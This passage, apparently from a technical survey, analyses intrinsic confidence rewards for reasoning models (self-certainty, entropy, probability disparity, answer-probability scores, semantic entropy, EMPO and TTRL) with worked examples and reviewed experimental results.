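Training runs reach the region where this matters. Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems with four different confidence rewards. Over the first hundred steps, the average negative log-probability per token fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the reward. Self-certainty rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2. At that point log-probability could improve by another 0.2 at most, whereas self-certainty could in principle go on rising. (A model trained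 with test cases as the reward barely moved on either measure, ending at 0.92 and 24.5.)

Because self-certainty has no upper limit, it also depends on different parts of a response than entropy does. Responses differ in average entropy mainly at the forks, where several next tokens are plausible, because the routine half of the text has almost no entropy. Self-certainty can vary by several nats (the unit of natural logarithms) among positions whose entropy is zero to two decimal places. One response may therefore score higher than another because its routine tokens were slightly more predictable.

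### Temperature and vocabulary

Self-certainty responds more strongly than entropy to temperature, which divides all the logits. In the "7 + 5 =" example, self-certainty rises from 0.15 at temperature 2 to 0.55 at temperature 1 and 1.76 at temperature 0.5. For a sharply peaked distribution, logsumexp is nearly equal to the largest logit, so self-certainty is roughly the gap between the largest logit and the mean, divided by the temperature, minus log *V*. Halving the temperature therefore almost doubles the part that depends on the logits.

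Changing the temperature can reverse which of two sets of logits has the higher self-certainty. At temperature 1, the logits (3, −1, −1, −1) have a self-certainty of 1.67 and (2, 2, −2, −2) have 1.33. At temperature 4, the values are 0.11 and 0.12. Researchers usually sample reasoning traces at much lower temperatures, where reversals are probably less common. But a researcher who samples at 0.6 and scores at 1 is still measuring something slightly different from one who uses 0.6 for both.

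The vocabulary matters because every entry has equal weight in the score, including words in other languages and symbols irrelevant to the text. Adding four tokens to distribution A, each with a probability of one in a million, leaves the model's output practically the same and changes entropy by less than 0.0001, but it raises self-certainty from 2.08 to 6.56. Scores from models with different vocabularies are therefore not directly comparable. Selection and GRPO avoid this problem because they only compare responses from one model.

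Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, which is easier to defend when the vocabulary is small. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to a simulated household robot that chooses among 20 discrete actions, such as turning its base or closing in on an object with its arm. Each action it rules out is one it could really take next. They add self-certainty to a reward for completing the task. When the robot had to find objects by their function ("something I can sit on"), success rose from 79.7% with the task reward alone to 89.7% with both. On two other tasks, the gains were 4.0 and 1.7 points.

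Even with 20 actions, Yong and colleagues had to give the self-certainty term a small weight, 0.1 against 10 for task success. They report that too large a weight made training unstable and led to collapse. An unbounded score is hard to combine with a success signal of fixed size because no single weight keeps the two in proportion as the score grows.

### Is self-certainty "mode-seeking"?

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* gives a theoretical reason for preferring self-certainty. It calls self-certainty mode-seeking, because the model's prediction is the second argument of the divergence, and calls entropy mode-covering. If this were right, self-certainty would push the model toward one favoured continuation, while entropy would allow several.

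The terms "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" come from a different problem, fitting a simple distribution to a complicated target by making a KL divergence as *small* as possible. Suppose the target has two peaks and the fitted distribution can have only one. Minimizing KL(target ‖ fit) is mode-covering. It stretches the fit over both peaks because the penalty is very large wherever the target has probability and the fit has almost none. Minimizing KL(fit ‖ target) is mode-seeking, since it lets the fit settle on a single peak. In self-certainty, the model takes the place of the fit in KL(target ‖ fit), so the usual label would be mode-covering, the opposite of the paper's.

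Training *maximizes* self-certainty, which turns the penalty into an incentive and pushes the model away from covering the vocabulary. But it doesn't push the model toward a single peak. If three tokens have a probability of one third each and the fourth has a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup>, self-certainty is 6.35, higher than for A or B. Lowering one token's probability toward zero can raise the score without limit, however the other tokens share the rest. KL(*p* ‖ *U*), by contrast, reaches its maximum only when one token has all the probability. If "mode-seeking" means a preference for a single peak, the term fits negative entropy better than self-certainty.

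The slopes with respect to the logits show the same thing. The slope of self-certainty with respect to the logit of token *j* is *p<sub>j</sub>* − 1/*V*, so raising the logit of any token with probability above 1/*V* increases the score. In distribution B this includes the runner-up, whose slope is +0.15. For negative entropy the slope is *p<sub>j</sub>*(log *p<sub>j</sub>* + *H*), which is −0.10 for the runner-up, so raising its logit lowers the reward. GRPO doesn't follow these slopes directly, since it only uses the score to compare sampled responses, but they show which changes in a distribution raise the score.

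He et al. notice part of the difficulty and leave self-certainty out of their proof sketch that intrinsic rewards sharpen a model, because a very unlikely response can also score high. They still expect the reward to produce a nearly deterministic model, since distance from uniform favours peaked distributions. The experiment by Jin et al. supports this, because log-probabilities per token also went close to zero under self-certainty. But the algebra permits other outcomes, so the explanation has to come from how networks change during training. Raising one logit above all the rest may be the easiest way for a network to increase the score.

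### When ruling out the rest is a good sign

Ranking B above A looks absurd if the model is evenly split between "12" and "13", but reasonable if it is split between "so" and "thus". A model that has narrowed 128,256 possible tokens to two synonyms has largely settled what to write, yet an entropy penalty would still penalise the remaining uncertainty, even though either word would do. The same applies to two valid first steps in a proof. On this view, self-certainty measures whether the model recognises the context, and leaves it free to choose among sensible continuations.

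Self-certainty can be just as high when the two leading candidates contradict each other as when they are synonyms. In arithmetic, the answer may depend on which of two digits comes next, and it doesn't help that the model has ruled out unrelated tokens. The next-token distribution alone can't distinguish these cases. Entropy has the opposite problem, because it counts a close choice between synonyms as just as uncertain as a close choice between answers. Which error does more harm depends on how often close choices are about wording rather than substance.

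Kang and colleagues offer some evidence that the unlikely tokens carry information. They compare two solutions to a quadratic equation, one that factors it wrongly in the first step and one that uses the quadratic formula correctly. The flawed solution makes no further mistakes, and its log-probabilities look about as good as those of the correct one, but its self-certainty stays lower through the later steps. Perhaps the model's predictions became less sharp because the working no longer fitted the problem. Such sensitivity to an earlier error would be valuable, but this is only one problem, and the two solutions use different methods, so the difference could come from factoring itself rather than the error.

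The tail of the distribution is also suspect because next-token pretraining barely constrains it. The gradient that lowers a wrong token's logit is proportional to that token's current probability, so at a probability of one in a billion it is about a billionth of its full strength. Training therefore has little effect on whether the probability is one in a billion or one in a trillion, yet that difference changes the log-probability of each such token by 6.9 nats. The individual values are likely to depend partly on incidental details of how the network is built. Their average could still be informative, since it reflects how far the leading logit is above the others.

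### Other anchors and other gaps

Kang and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on whether the whole vocabulary needs an equal vote. They replaced the uniform distribution in the definition with an *empirical* one, made from the frequencies of tokens in the model's own responses to the MATH training questions, eight per question. If *e<sub>j</sub>* is the frequency of token *j*, the score becomes Σ *e<sub>j</sub>* log(*e<sub>j</sub>*/*p<sub>j</sub>*). Common tokens in mathematical text now carry most of the weight, and tokens that never occur there carry essentially none. They then used both versions to select the best of 8 or 64 responses, with these accuracies in percent:

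| Test set | Responses to choose from | Uniform anchor | Empirical anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8 | 54.60 | 54.70 |
| MATH | 64 | 56.46 | 56.78 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 87.19 | 85.97 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 88.55 | 86.35 |

On MATH, the two anchors differ by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, which is too little to interpret because all the figures come from a single trial. Giving weight to tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens seems to have made no difference there. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the empirical anchor scored 1.2 points lower than the uniform anchor with 8 samples and 2.2 points lower with 64. Kang and colleagues think the likely cause is a mismatch between GSM8K responses and the text used to build the empirical anchor. Building an anchor from GSM8K responses would test that explanation. They recommend the uniform anchor because it generalizes better.

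They also tried measures with no anchor. The first, derived from *Gini impurity*, is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σ *p<sub>j</sub>*². It is the single-token counterpart of Li and colleagues' objective, and it can't exceed 1. Squaring makes small probabilities even smaller, so the score depends almost entirely on the most probable tokens.

*Distributional perplexity* is the negative of *e* raised to the token entropy, so higher values mean more confidence. At a single position, it ranks distributions exactly as negative entropy does. Averaged over a whole response, the two rankings can differ because the exponential gives extra weight to the most uncertain positions. For example, if one response has entropies of 0 and 2 at its two positions and another has 1.1 at both, the first has the lower average entropy (1.0 against 1.1). But its average perplexity, before negation, is 4.2 against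 3.0, so distributional perplexity ranks the second as more confident. It suits users who consider one very uncertain position worse than mild uncertainty throughout.

*Probability disparity* goes furthest from self-certainty. It is the gap between the two highest probabilities and ignores every other token. All three alternatives rank A above B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 5.88 |
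| Sum of squared probabilities | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Distributional perplexity (negative) | −1.18 | −1.96 |
| Probability disparity | 0.96 | 0.20 |

Probability disparity also has a limitation, since it measures how far the most likely token leads the second but ignores how many other candidates there are. A distribution with one token at 0.4 and six at 0.1 has a gap of 0.3, larger than the 0.2 of distribution B, even though its entropy is 1.75 and the model is choosing among seven candidates. An exact tie between two tokens scores zero, and so does a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary.

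Neither self-certainty nor probability disparity has the token dependence of log-probability.

The papers also differ in where they compute the disparity. Jin and colleagues average the gap over every position in the response. He and colleagues attribute the same reward to a method called RLSF, and their formula sums the gaps over only the tokens of the final answer. For a 500-token response that ends in a three-token answer, the average depends almost entirely on the 497 tokens before the answer, whose gaps the sum leaves out.

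## Scoring the final answer or the whole reasoning trace

Log-probability, entropy, self-certainty and probability disparity can each be computed over every token or over the final answer alone. Another option is to measure how likely the model is to reach a given answer across all possible reasoning traces, rather than scoring a single response. Papers describe all of these as the model's confidence in its answer, but these measures can favour different answers.

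### Three quantities

Let *x* be the prompt, *c* the reasoning trace and *a* the final answer. Whole-response confidence averages a token-level measure over every token of *c* and *a*. *Conditional answer probability*, P(*a* | *x*, *c*), is the chance that the model writes *a* after one particular trace. *Summed answer probability*, P(*a* | *x*), is the chance that it ends at *a* after any trace:

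$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, c)$$

Each term multiplies the chance of writing a trace by the chance of giving the answer *a* after it. Suppose a model can write only three traces:

| Trace | Probability of the trace | Answer | Probability of the answer given the trace | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | A | 0.99 | 0.396 |
| 2 | 0.35 | B | 0.98 | 0.343 |
| 3 | 0.25 | B | 0.98 | 0.245 |

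The conditional score ranks A first, by 0.99 to 0.98. The summed score ranks B first, because B's two products add up to 0.588, against 0.396 for A. The remaining 0.016 is too small to change the order. Response probability, shown in the last column, ranks A first like the conditional score, because B's probability is split between two traces.

In training, the two answer scores favor different answers. For example, a group of 20 responses might contain eight copies of trace 1, seven of trace 2 and five of trace 3. With the conditional score as the reward, GRPO gives each response with answer A an advantage of +1.22 and each response with answer B an advantage of −0.82. With the summed score, the advantages are −1.22 and +0.82. The advantages are the same size in both cases, even though the conditional scores differ by only 0.01 and the summed scores by 0.19.

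Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) argue in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* for using each answer's summed probability, because many derivations can support one answer. Earlier *power sampling* methods raise each whole response's probability to a power and rescale the results to sum to 1. In the example, a power of 4 lifts A's share from about 40% to 58%, whereas applying it to the summed answer probabilities lifts B's share to 83%.

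Their sampling method, which approximates the second calculation, outperformed power sampling on mathematics and code with Qwen models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It also ran up to 38 times faster on long problems. On mathematics it only came close to majority voting, which already works well when answers are easy to compare. These experiments changed how the models produced answers and involved no training.

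### Estimating the sum

Nobody can compute the sum exactly for a real model. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10<sup>2554</sup> traces of 500 tokens. Adding up the products for the few traces at hand would give a total near zero, because each trace has a minute probability. But the sum is also the average of P(*a* | *x*, *c*) over traces that the model samples, so one can draw *N* traces and compute

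$$\hat{P}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a \mid x, c_i)$$

The weights P(*c* | *x*) are not needed because likely traces already appear more often in the sample. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) uses an estimate that takes less compute, the share of sampled responses that end in *a*. This estimate requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, but no access to probabilities.

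*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that this share is an unbiased estimate of the model's answer probability. Its error therefore comes entirely from variance, which falls in proportion to 1/*N*, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. Small groups are unreliable. If the leftover probability in the example goes to the opposite answer, A still wins a five-sample vote about a third of the time. Averaging the conditional probabilities instead of counting answers would reduce the variance by only 6%, because those probabilities are already close to 0 or 1.

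"Unbiased" here describes the estimate of how likely the model is to give an answer. If most of the model's traces share a mistake, more samples only make the estimate of the wrong answer's probability more precise.

### Why the conditional score is often close to 1

The trace usually contains the answer before the model writes its final answer. A trace that ends with "40 + 24 = 64" makes "64" almost certain as the final answer, and one that ends with "the total is 60" does the same for "60". So the score of the final answer conditional on the trace mostly measures whether the model copies its own conclusion.

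*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) compared trial answers at intermediate reasoning steps with the final answer, for five reasoning models on five benchmarks. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. Some of those early matches may have been guesses, or answers that the model dropped and later returned to, so the share of tokens written after the model settled on its answer is probably smaller.

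In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call the effect *implicit answer conditioning*. They studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In one example, the model answers "3 inches" both with and without a reasoning trace, but the correct answer is 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rises over the course of the trace and ends higher than it was without a trace.

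Across four models and four sets of image questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning also made the probability, perplexity and entropy of the answer tokens worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, even where accuracy rose. The effect was larger for a model trained to reason. Agreement among ten sampled answers, which estimates the summed probability of the favoured answer, remained reliable. Confidence was lower on average for longer traces, so length alone doesn't explain the overconfidence.

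These rankings compare answers to different questions, whereas best-of-N and GRPO compare responses to one question. The mechanism should apply there too, because each trace makes its own answer nearly certain, but Welch and colleagues didn't test that. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that reasoning raises text-only language models' confidence in their multiple-choice answers, especially wrong ones.

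Entropy shows how much the conditional score misses. Write *A* for the final answer and *C* for the trace, both as random quantities. The uncertainty about the answer then splits into two parts:

$$H(A) = H(A \mid C) + I(A; C)$$

The first part, H(*A* | *C*), is the uncertainty that remains once the trace is known. The second, the *mutual information* I(*A*; *C*), is the uncertainty that the trace resolves. In the three-trace example, again with the leftover probability on the opposite answer, the total is 0.68, with 0.08 from the first part and 0.60 from the second. Most of the uncertainty about the answer therefore comes from not knowing which trace the model will write, and a score that takes the trace as given does not measure that uncertainty.

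For the same reason, sampling answers and averaging their negative log-probabilities, each conditioned on its own trace, estimates the 0.08, not the 0.68. Welch and colleagues note that this average can be low even when the sampled answers disagree, as long as the model assigns each answer a high probability given its trace.

RENT and EM-RL score the tokens of individual responses, so their rewards can rise because the model settles on one wording, even if it gives each answer as often as before. However, *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* cites both among methods that minimize the entropy of the summed answer distribution.

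*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) connects the two answer scores by an inequality. For a fixed answer, the average of log P(*a* | *x*, *c*) over traces can't exceed log P(*a* | *x*), apart from a penalty that applies when the model drifts from its starting point. For answer B in the example, the bound corresponds to a probability of 0.16, well below the true 0.59. Computing the bound also requires scoring B after every trace, including the one that ended in A. The inequality doesn't cover comparisons of each trace's confidence in its own answer.

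### What answer confidence can detect

Scoring only the answer span still has practical advantages, because the span is short and excludes tokens that only reflect a choice of phrasing. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) obtained large gains from scoring confidence on the answer span before anyone used that confidence as a training reward.

They gave pretrained models a question without asking for any reasoning. Their method takes the ten likeliest first tokens, continues each one greedily, and keeps the path with the highest average probability disparity over the answer tokens. With PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, this beat selection by log-probability on the first 100 GSM8K questions. It also won on a task that asks whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year:

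| Method | GSM8K, first 100 questions | Even or odd year |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44% | 57% |
| Highest summed log-probability of ten paths | 37% | 55% |
| Highest average log-probability of ten paths | 51% | 57% |
| Highest answer disparity of ten paths | 72% | 95% |

One of their examples is the question about sixteen glasses that Kang and colleagues also use. Four paths give $60 with no working and have disparities between 0.029 and 0.058. A fifth includes the price calculations, gives $64 and has a disparity of 0.994. Among the 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the paths with the highest answer disparity contained step-by-step reasoning.

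This suggests that the score mainly separated answers reached through reasoning from guesses. A model that answers immediately has no earlier conclusion to copy, so its uncertainty shows in the answer tokens. In most reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, nearly every response contains a trace, so this contrast largely disappears. The 72% is therefore weak evidence that answer confidence can distinguish a sound trace from a flawed one.

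The glasses example is also a reason not to rely on the summed score everywhere. If a model usually skips the working, most of the traces in the sum are guesses. Most of the printed paths in the example end in $60, so a vote among them would choose the wrong answer. Wang and Zhou took a majority vote over ordinary sampled responses from PaLM-2 Large, again without a reasoning prompt. This scored 40.6% on GSM8K, against 63.2% for their method.

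They recommend adding up the disparities of all paths that reach the same answer. For the five printed paths, the totals are 0.18 for $60 and 0.99 for $64.

### RLSF

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, turned this selection rule into a training method, RLSF. A frozen copy of the model writes ten responses per question in the way Wang and Zhou describe. To find the answer span, the program appends "So the answer is" to a response, lets the model complete the sentence, and looks for the completed answer in the original text. It then averages the disparity over the answer tokens and ranks the ten responses.

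Training uses the average only to rank responses. The rankings become pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which train a separate reward model, and that model's score is the reward for reinforcement learning. The reward model takes the whole response as input, so it can learn to reward features of the reasoning even though the preference labels came from the answer tokens.

On pairs of mathematical responses that people had ranked, the two RLSF reward models matched the human choice 76% and 81% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and about 97% for reward models trained on human preferences. Answer confidence therefore carries some information about quality, though far less than human judgments do.

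The accuracy gains were uneven. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 53.7% to 58.6% on GSM8K but fell from 79.4% to 78.1% on MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gained 2.6 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MultiArith. The gains also depended on the training method. When van Niekerk and colleagues trained directly on the preference pairs, without the separate reward model, both models fell below their starting accuracy on both sets.

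Their calibration figures support the point about copied conclusions. They report *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. When the Qwen model answered MultiArith questions with Wang and Zhou's method, its accuracy was 77.77% and its calibration error was 22.22 points. The two add up to almost 100, as they would if the model had given nearly every answer, right or wrong, a probability close to 1.

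van Niekerk and colleagues warn that RLSF may reinforce errors that the model makes confidently. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question asks what a person gains by studying a new subject. The model chose "fatigue" with probability 0.993 before training and 0.712 afterwards. The correct answer, "knowledge", rose from 0.004 to 0.138. The confidence had become more reasonable, but the answer was still wrong.

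### Finding the answer

An answer-only score also depends on the program that locates the answer. *GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of locating it for Wang and Zhou's method. One takes the last number, or the last "yes" or "no". The other appends "So the answer is:" and scores the continuation. Switching to the second often lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MultiArith toward the greedy baseline, and lowered it by 5 to 12 points on yes-or-no questions about sports. The prompted continuation may be easier to predict because the answer already appears in the text above it.

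Luo and colleagues also looked at 100 GSM8K questions where the greedy path was wrong. Among the alternative paths they report, correct ones had average answer confidences between 0.62 and 0.74, and incorrect ones between 0.09 and 0.20. The gap is wide, but it comes from the same unprompted setting as Wang and Zhou's results, so much of it may again be the difference between working through a problem and guessing the answer.

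The paper's method multiplies the answer disparity by a factor that grows with the length of the reasoning, then pools the scores of answers that mean the same thing. Replacing disparity with entropy lowered GSM8K accuracy from 21.8% to 18.3% for Gemma-7B and from 18.0% to 14.1% for Mistral-7B. Taking the single most confident path instead of pooling lowered it further, to 15.3% and 12.8%. In these tests, pooling affected accuracy more than the choice between disparity and entropy.

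### What the rest of the trace adds

A score computed only from the answer tokens leaves out the model's confidence in its earlier reasoning. If the model makes an algebra mistake and then continues without further errors, it can be as confident in its answer as it would be in a correct one. Scoring every token includes those where the mistake occurred, and low confidence there can lower the total.

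Kang and colleagues use their main example, the quadratic equation, to defend averaging. In that example, an early factoring error was accompanied by lower self-certainty in the later steps. Reward models that grade each step usually take the lowest grade as the grade of the response, so one bad step gives the whole response a low grade. Kang and colleagues argue that an average can also reflect the bad step, because the error lowers confidence in everything that follows.

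They add that self-certainty distinguishes the correct solution from the first token onward, while perplexity does so only later. This is impossible at the first token itself, because both solutions follow the same prompt and so have the same next-token distribution there. If the gap in self-certainty appears within the next few words, before there is much algebra to get wrong, that strengthens the suspicion that it comes from the choice of method rather than the error.

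However, averaging entropy over the whole trace gives the final answer little weight. In a 500-token response with a three-token answer, going from complete certainty to an entropy of 1 at all three answer tokens raises the average by only 0.006. Most of the average comes from forking tokens such as "thus" and "since", so the average mostly measures how predictable the wording is.

Fluent text can score well without reaching an answer. Kang and colleagues found that, on difficult MATH problems, perplexity disproportionately favoured responses that gave no answer. An answer-only score avoids this because such responses have no answer tokens to score.

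One alternative is to keep the sequence of token confidences instead of averaging it. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains a classifier to predict correctness from this sequence, without access to the question, the text or the answer. But the classifier learns from responses already marked right or wrong, so its output isn't an intrinsic reward. Any score taken over the trace also calls for caution, because an effect of length can be mistaken for a signal about correctness (*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, 2026).

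### RENT's comparison of token subsets

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the choice of tokens directly. Before training, they computed negative entropy over nine subsets of each response and measured how well each one correlated with accuracy on three datasets. The subsets were:

- the first part of the response, the last part, and the last ten tokens
- a random selection of tokens
- everything after the marker that closes the thinking section
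- everything after the start of the boxed answer
- everything after an equals sign
- the tokens of the final answer, with or without its earlier occurrences in the trace

Most of the correlations were positive, and the correlation for the last part was much stronger than for the first. But the final answer's own tokens correlated only weakly with accuracy, whether or not earlier occurrences of the answer were included. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which lists the final-answer tokens among those with the strongest correlation. Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude from the experiment that minimizing the entropy of the answer tokens isn't sufficient.

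RENT describes the result as counterintuitive, but implicit answer conditioning would predict it. If almost every answer has a probability near 1, the score varies too little to correlate well with accuracy. The last part of the response also includes the final steps and any checking, where a model that hasn't settled on an answer may still give several continuations substantial probability. This would also reconcile the result with Wang and Zhou's, since the models in RENT were asked to reason step by step and rarely answered without a trace.

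These correlations may also arise partly because some questions are harder than others, so they are better evidence of where confidence varies than of which tokens to use for ranking responses to the same question.

### Scoring an answer that the trace did not choose

Measuring the answer's probability before the trace is finished avoids some of the saturation near 1. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) interrupts a trace at several points, asks for a trial answer each time, and takes the geometric mean of that answer's token probabilities. It then trains the model to predict this figure as a percentage. The fine-tuned model can reach the same correct answers with substantially shorter reasoning, even though it isn't asked for a confidence figure at inference. Because the model is trained to predict the figure rather than maximize it, the training doesn't reward rushing to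 a confident answer.

Another group of methods scores a known correct answer instead of the model's own. If *a*\* is that reference answer, the reward is P(*a*\* | *x*, *c*). In the three-trace example, if B is correct and trace 1 gives it a probability of 0.01, the rewards are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.98, so the wrong trace scores far below the other two. When each trace was scored on its own answer, the wrong trace scored 0.01 higher than the others.

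The two kinds of reward are easy to confuse because they share a formula and use only the model's probabilities. Yang and colleagues separate them by where the information comes from, and call methods that need an available target *reference-dependent*. The target *a*\* is a label, since someone has to supply it for every question. Results from these methods are therefore not evidence that a model's confidence in its own answers can replace an answer key.

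## Semantic entropy and agreement among clustered answers

Once a model has written out its reasoning, it assigns the conclusion a probability close to 1, so its confidence in one response doesn't show whether another sample would reach a different answer. Comparing the answers from several samples shows how much they disagree, and semantic entropy expresses that disagreement as a single number. Two training methods, EMPO and TTRL, reward responses for agreeing with the other samples.

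### Uncertainty about wording

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy because a model can split its probability among different phrasings of the same answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.943. Merging the two strings that mean Paris gives a semantic entropy of 0.325.

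The difference of 0.618 is uncertainty about wording. If *S* is the string and *M* its meaning, then

$$H(S) = H(M) + H(S \mid M)$$

The wording term, H(*S* | *M*), is never negative, so the entropy over strings is at least as high as the entropy over meanings. For whole reasoning responses, wording probably accounts for nearly all of the string entropy. Summed token entropy also includes the wording term.

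### From samples to a number

The procedure has four steps.

1. *Sample several answers to one question.* Kuhn and colleagues used ten.
2. *Put answers with the same meaning into one answer group.* Two answers match if each entails the other, given the question. Kuhn and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, a small language model that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. For mathematics, a program can simply compare the final answers.
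3. *Estimate the probability of each answer group.* One way is to add up the probabilities of the sampled strings in it and rescale the totals to sum to 1. Another is to use the group's share of the samples.
4. *Compute the entropy of these probabilities.*

The entailment test runs in both directions because a detailed answer entails a vague one but not the reverse. Each answer is tested together with the question because "Paris" alone is not a claim and can't entail anything.

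Suppose eight responses fall into answer groups of 5, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the entropy is 0.29 + 0.35 + 0.26 = 0.90 nats. With eight responses, the entropy can range from 0, when all the answers are identical, to 2.08, when they are all different.

Kuhn and colleagues present a different estimator, an equally weighted average of the answer groups' negative log-probabilities. Here it gives 1.31, because the single stray answer counts as much as the five that agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, weight each group by its probability, which gives 0.90. They call the version that uses each group's share of the sampled answers as its probability *discrete* semantic entropy, and it needs no access to the model's probabilities.

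### Semantic entropy as an error detector

Both groups of researchers used semantic entropy to predict which questions a model would get wrong. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC is 0.5 for a confidence score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, Kuhn and colleagues obtained 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage. Simply counting the answer groups gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the ten samples formed 1.89 answer groups on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The best sampling temperature was 0.5, because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones produced less accurate answers.

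In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy scored an average of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as different. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticizes the original method for lacking a proper theoretical grounding, which seems fair given the equal weights in the printed estimator. The paper derives semantic entropy from the standard treatment of uncertainty in classifiers and reports better error detection on several question-answering tasks.

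All the responses to a question share one semantic entropy value, so semantic entropy can compare different questions, as these tests do, but not responses to the same question. As a reward in GRPO, it would give every response an advantage of zero. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses it to order training questions from easy to hard, while an answer key supplies the reward.

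### Rewarding each response with its share

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which rewards each response with the fraction of responses in its answer group. In the example, the five responses that agree earn 0.625 each, the pair earn 0.25 each and the last one earns 0.125.

A response lands in answer group *j* with probability *p<sub>j</sub>* and then earns *p<sub>j</sub>*, so the expected reward is the sum of the squared shares:

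$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_j p_j \cdot p_j = \sum_j p_j^2$$

For the eight responses this is 0.391 + 0.063 + 0.016 = 0.469. The sum is the chance that two independent samples give the same answer, whereas Li and colleagues' RLSC objective is the chance that the whole responses match.

The sum of squares is not semantic entropy, although both reach their best value when all the responses agree. Rewarding the *logarithm* of the share would give negative semantic entropy exactly:

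$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_j] = \sum_j p_j \log p_j = -H$$

The two objectives can rank the certainty of two sets of responses differently. Answer groups of 5, 1, 1 and 1 have an average share of 0.438 and an entropy of 1.07. Groups of 4, 3 and 1 have both a lower average share, 0.406, and a lower entropy, 0.97. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe EMPO as minimizing semantic entropy only approximately.

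The table shows the GRPO advantages for the eight responses under both rewards and under the majority-vote reward, which is 1 for the most frequent answer and 0 for any other.

| Answer group | Share | Advantage, share reward | Advantage, log-share reward | Advantage, majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 responses | 0.625 | +0.76 | +0.73 | +0.77 |
| 2 responses | 0.25 | −1.07 | −0.82 | −1.29 |
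| 1 response | 0.125 | −1.68 | −2.00 | −1.29 |

The log-share reward is hardest on the rarest answer, while the majority vote treats all minority answers alike.

Small samples inflate the average share because each response is counted as agreeing with itself. If the true sum of squares is 0.469, samples of eight responses will give 0.535 on average. This doesn't change the ranking of answers, but the training reward slightly overstates how often the model's answers agree with each other.

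### Paying only the largest answer group

The majority-vote reward comes from *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning) by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who train a model on the test questions without the correct answers. The model writes 64 responses to a question, a program takes the most frequent answer as the label, and the update uses 32 of the responses. The expected reward is the share of responses in the largest answer group, which is 0.625 in the example.

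He and colleagues describe EMPO as "soft majority voting". Except in ties, the softness matters only when there are at least three answer groups. With two unequal groups, EMPO and TTRL each produce just two different rewards, and GRPO rescales them to the same advantages. In a four-to-four tie, EMPO gives all eight responses the same reward, so the question provides no training signal. TTRL's published code still selects one answer as the majority, so four responses receive an advantage of +1 and four receive −1, based only on the order in which the program counted them.

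Zuo and colleagues explain that a wrong label may do limited damage because an incorrect response still gets the right reward, zero, as long as it differs from the label. They call this a "lucky hit". When they began training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's answers were scattered, and the most frequent one made up just 16.6% of the predictions.

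The 92% reward accuracy is only limited reassurance, because a model that is usually wrong can also have a high reward accuracy. Most of its responses should get zero, and many of them do. Suppose that among 64 responses, ten share a wrong answer, three are correct and the other 51 give scattered wrong answers. The shared wrong answer wins the vote. The 51 scattered responses correctly get zero, so 80% of the rewards are right. But every positive reward goes to a wrong response, with an advantage of +2.32, and the three correct responses get −0.43, the same as the scattered wrong ones.

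EMPO would at least give the three correct responses a higher reward than the scattered ones. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar case against discarding the distribution of answers. Its theorem states that the vote carries no more information about correctness than the response itself. This is true of every reward, because the response already determines whether it is correct, so the theorem is no argument against voting in particular. The paper's informal argument, that a vote treats the second most common answer like a random mistake, is stronger.

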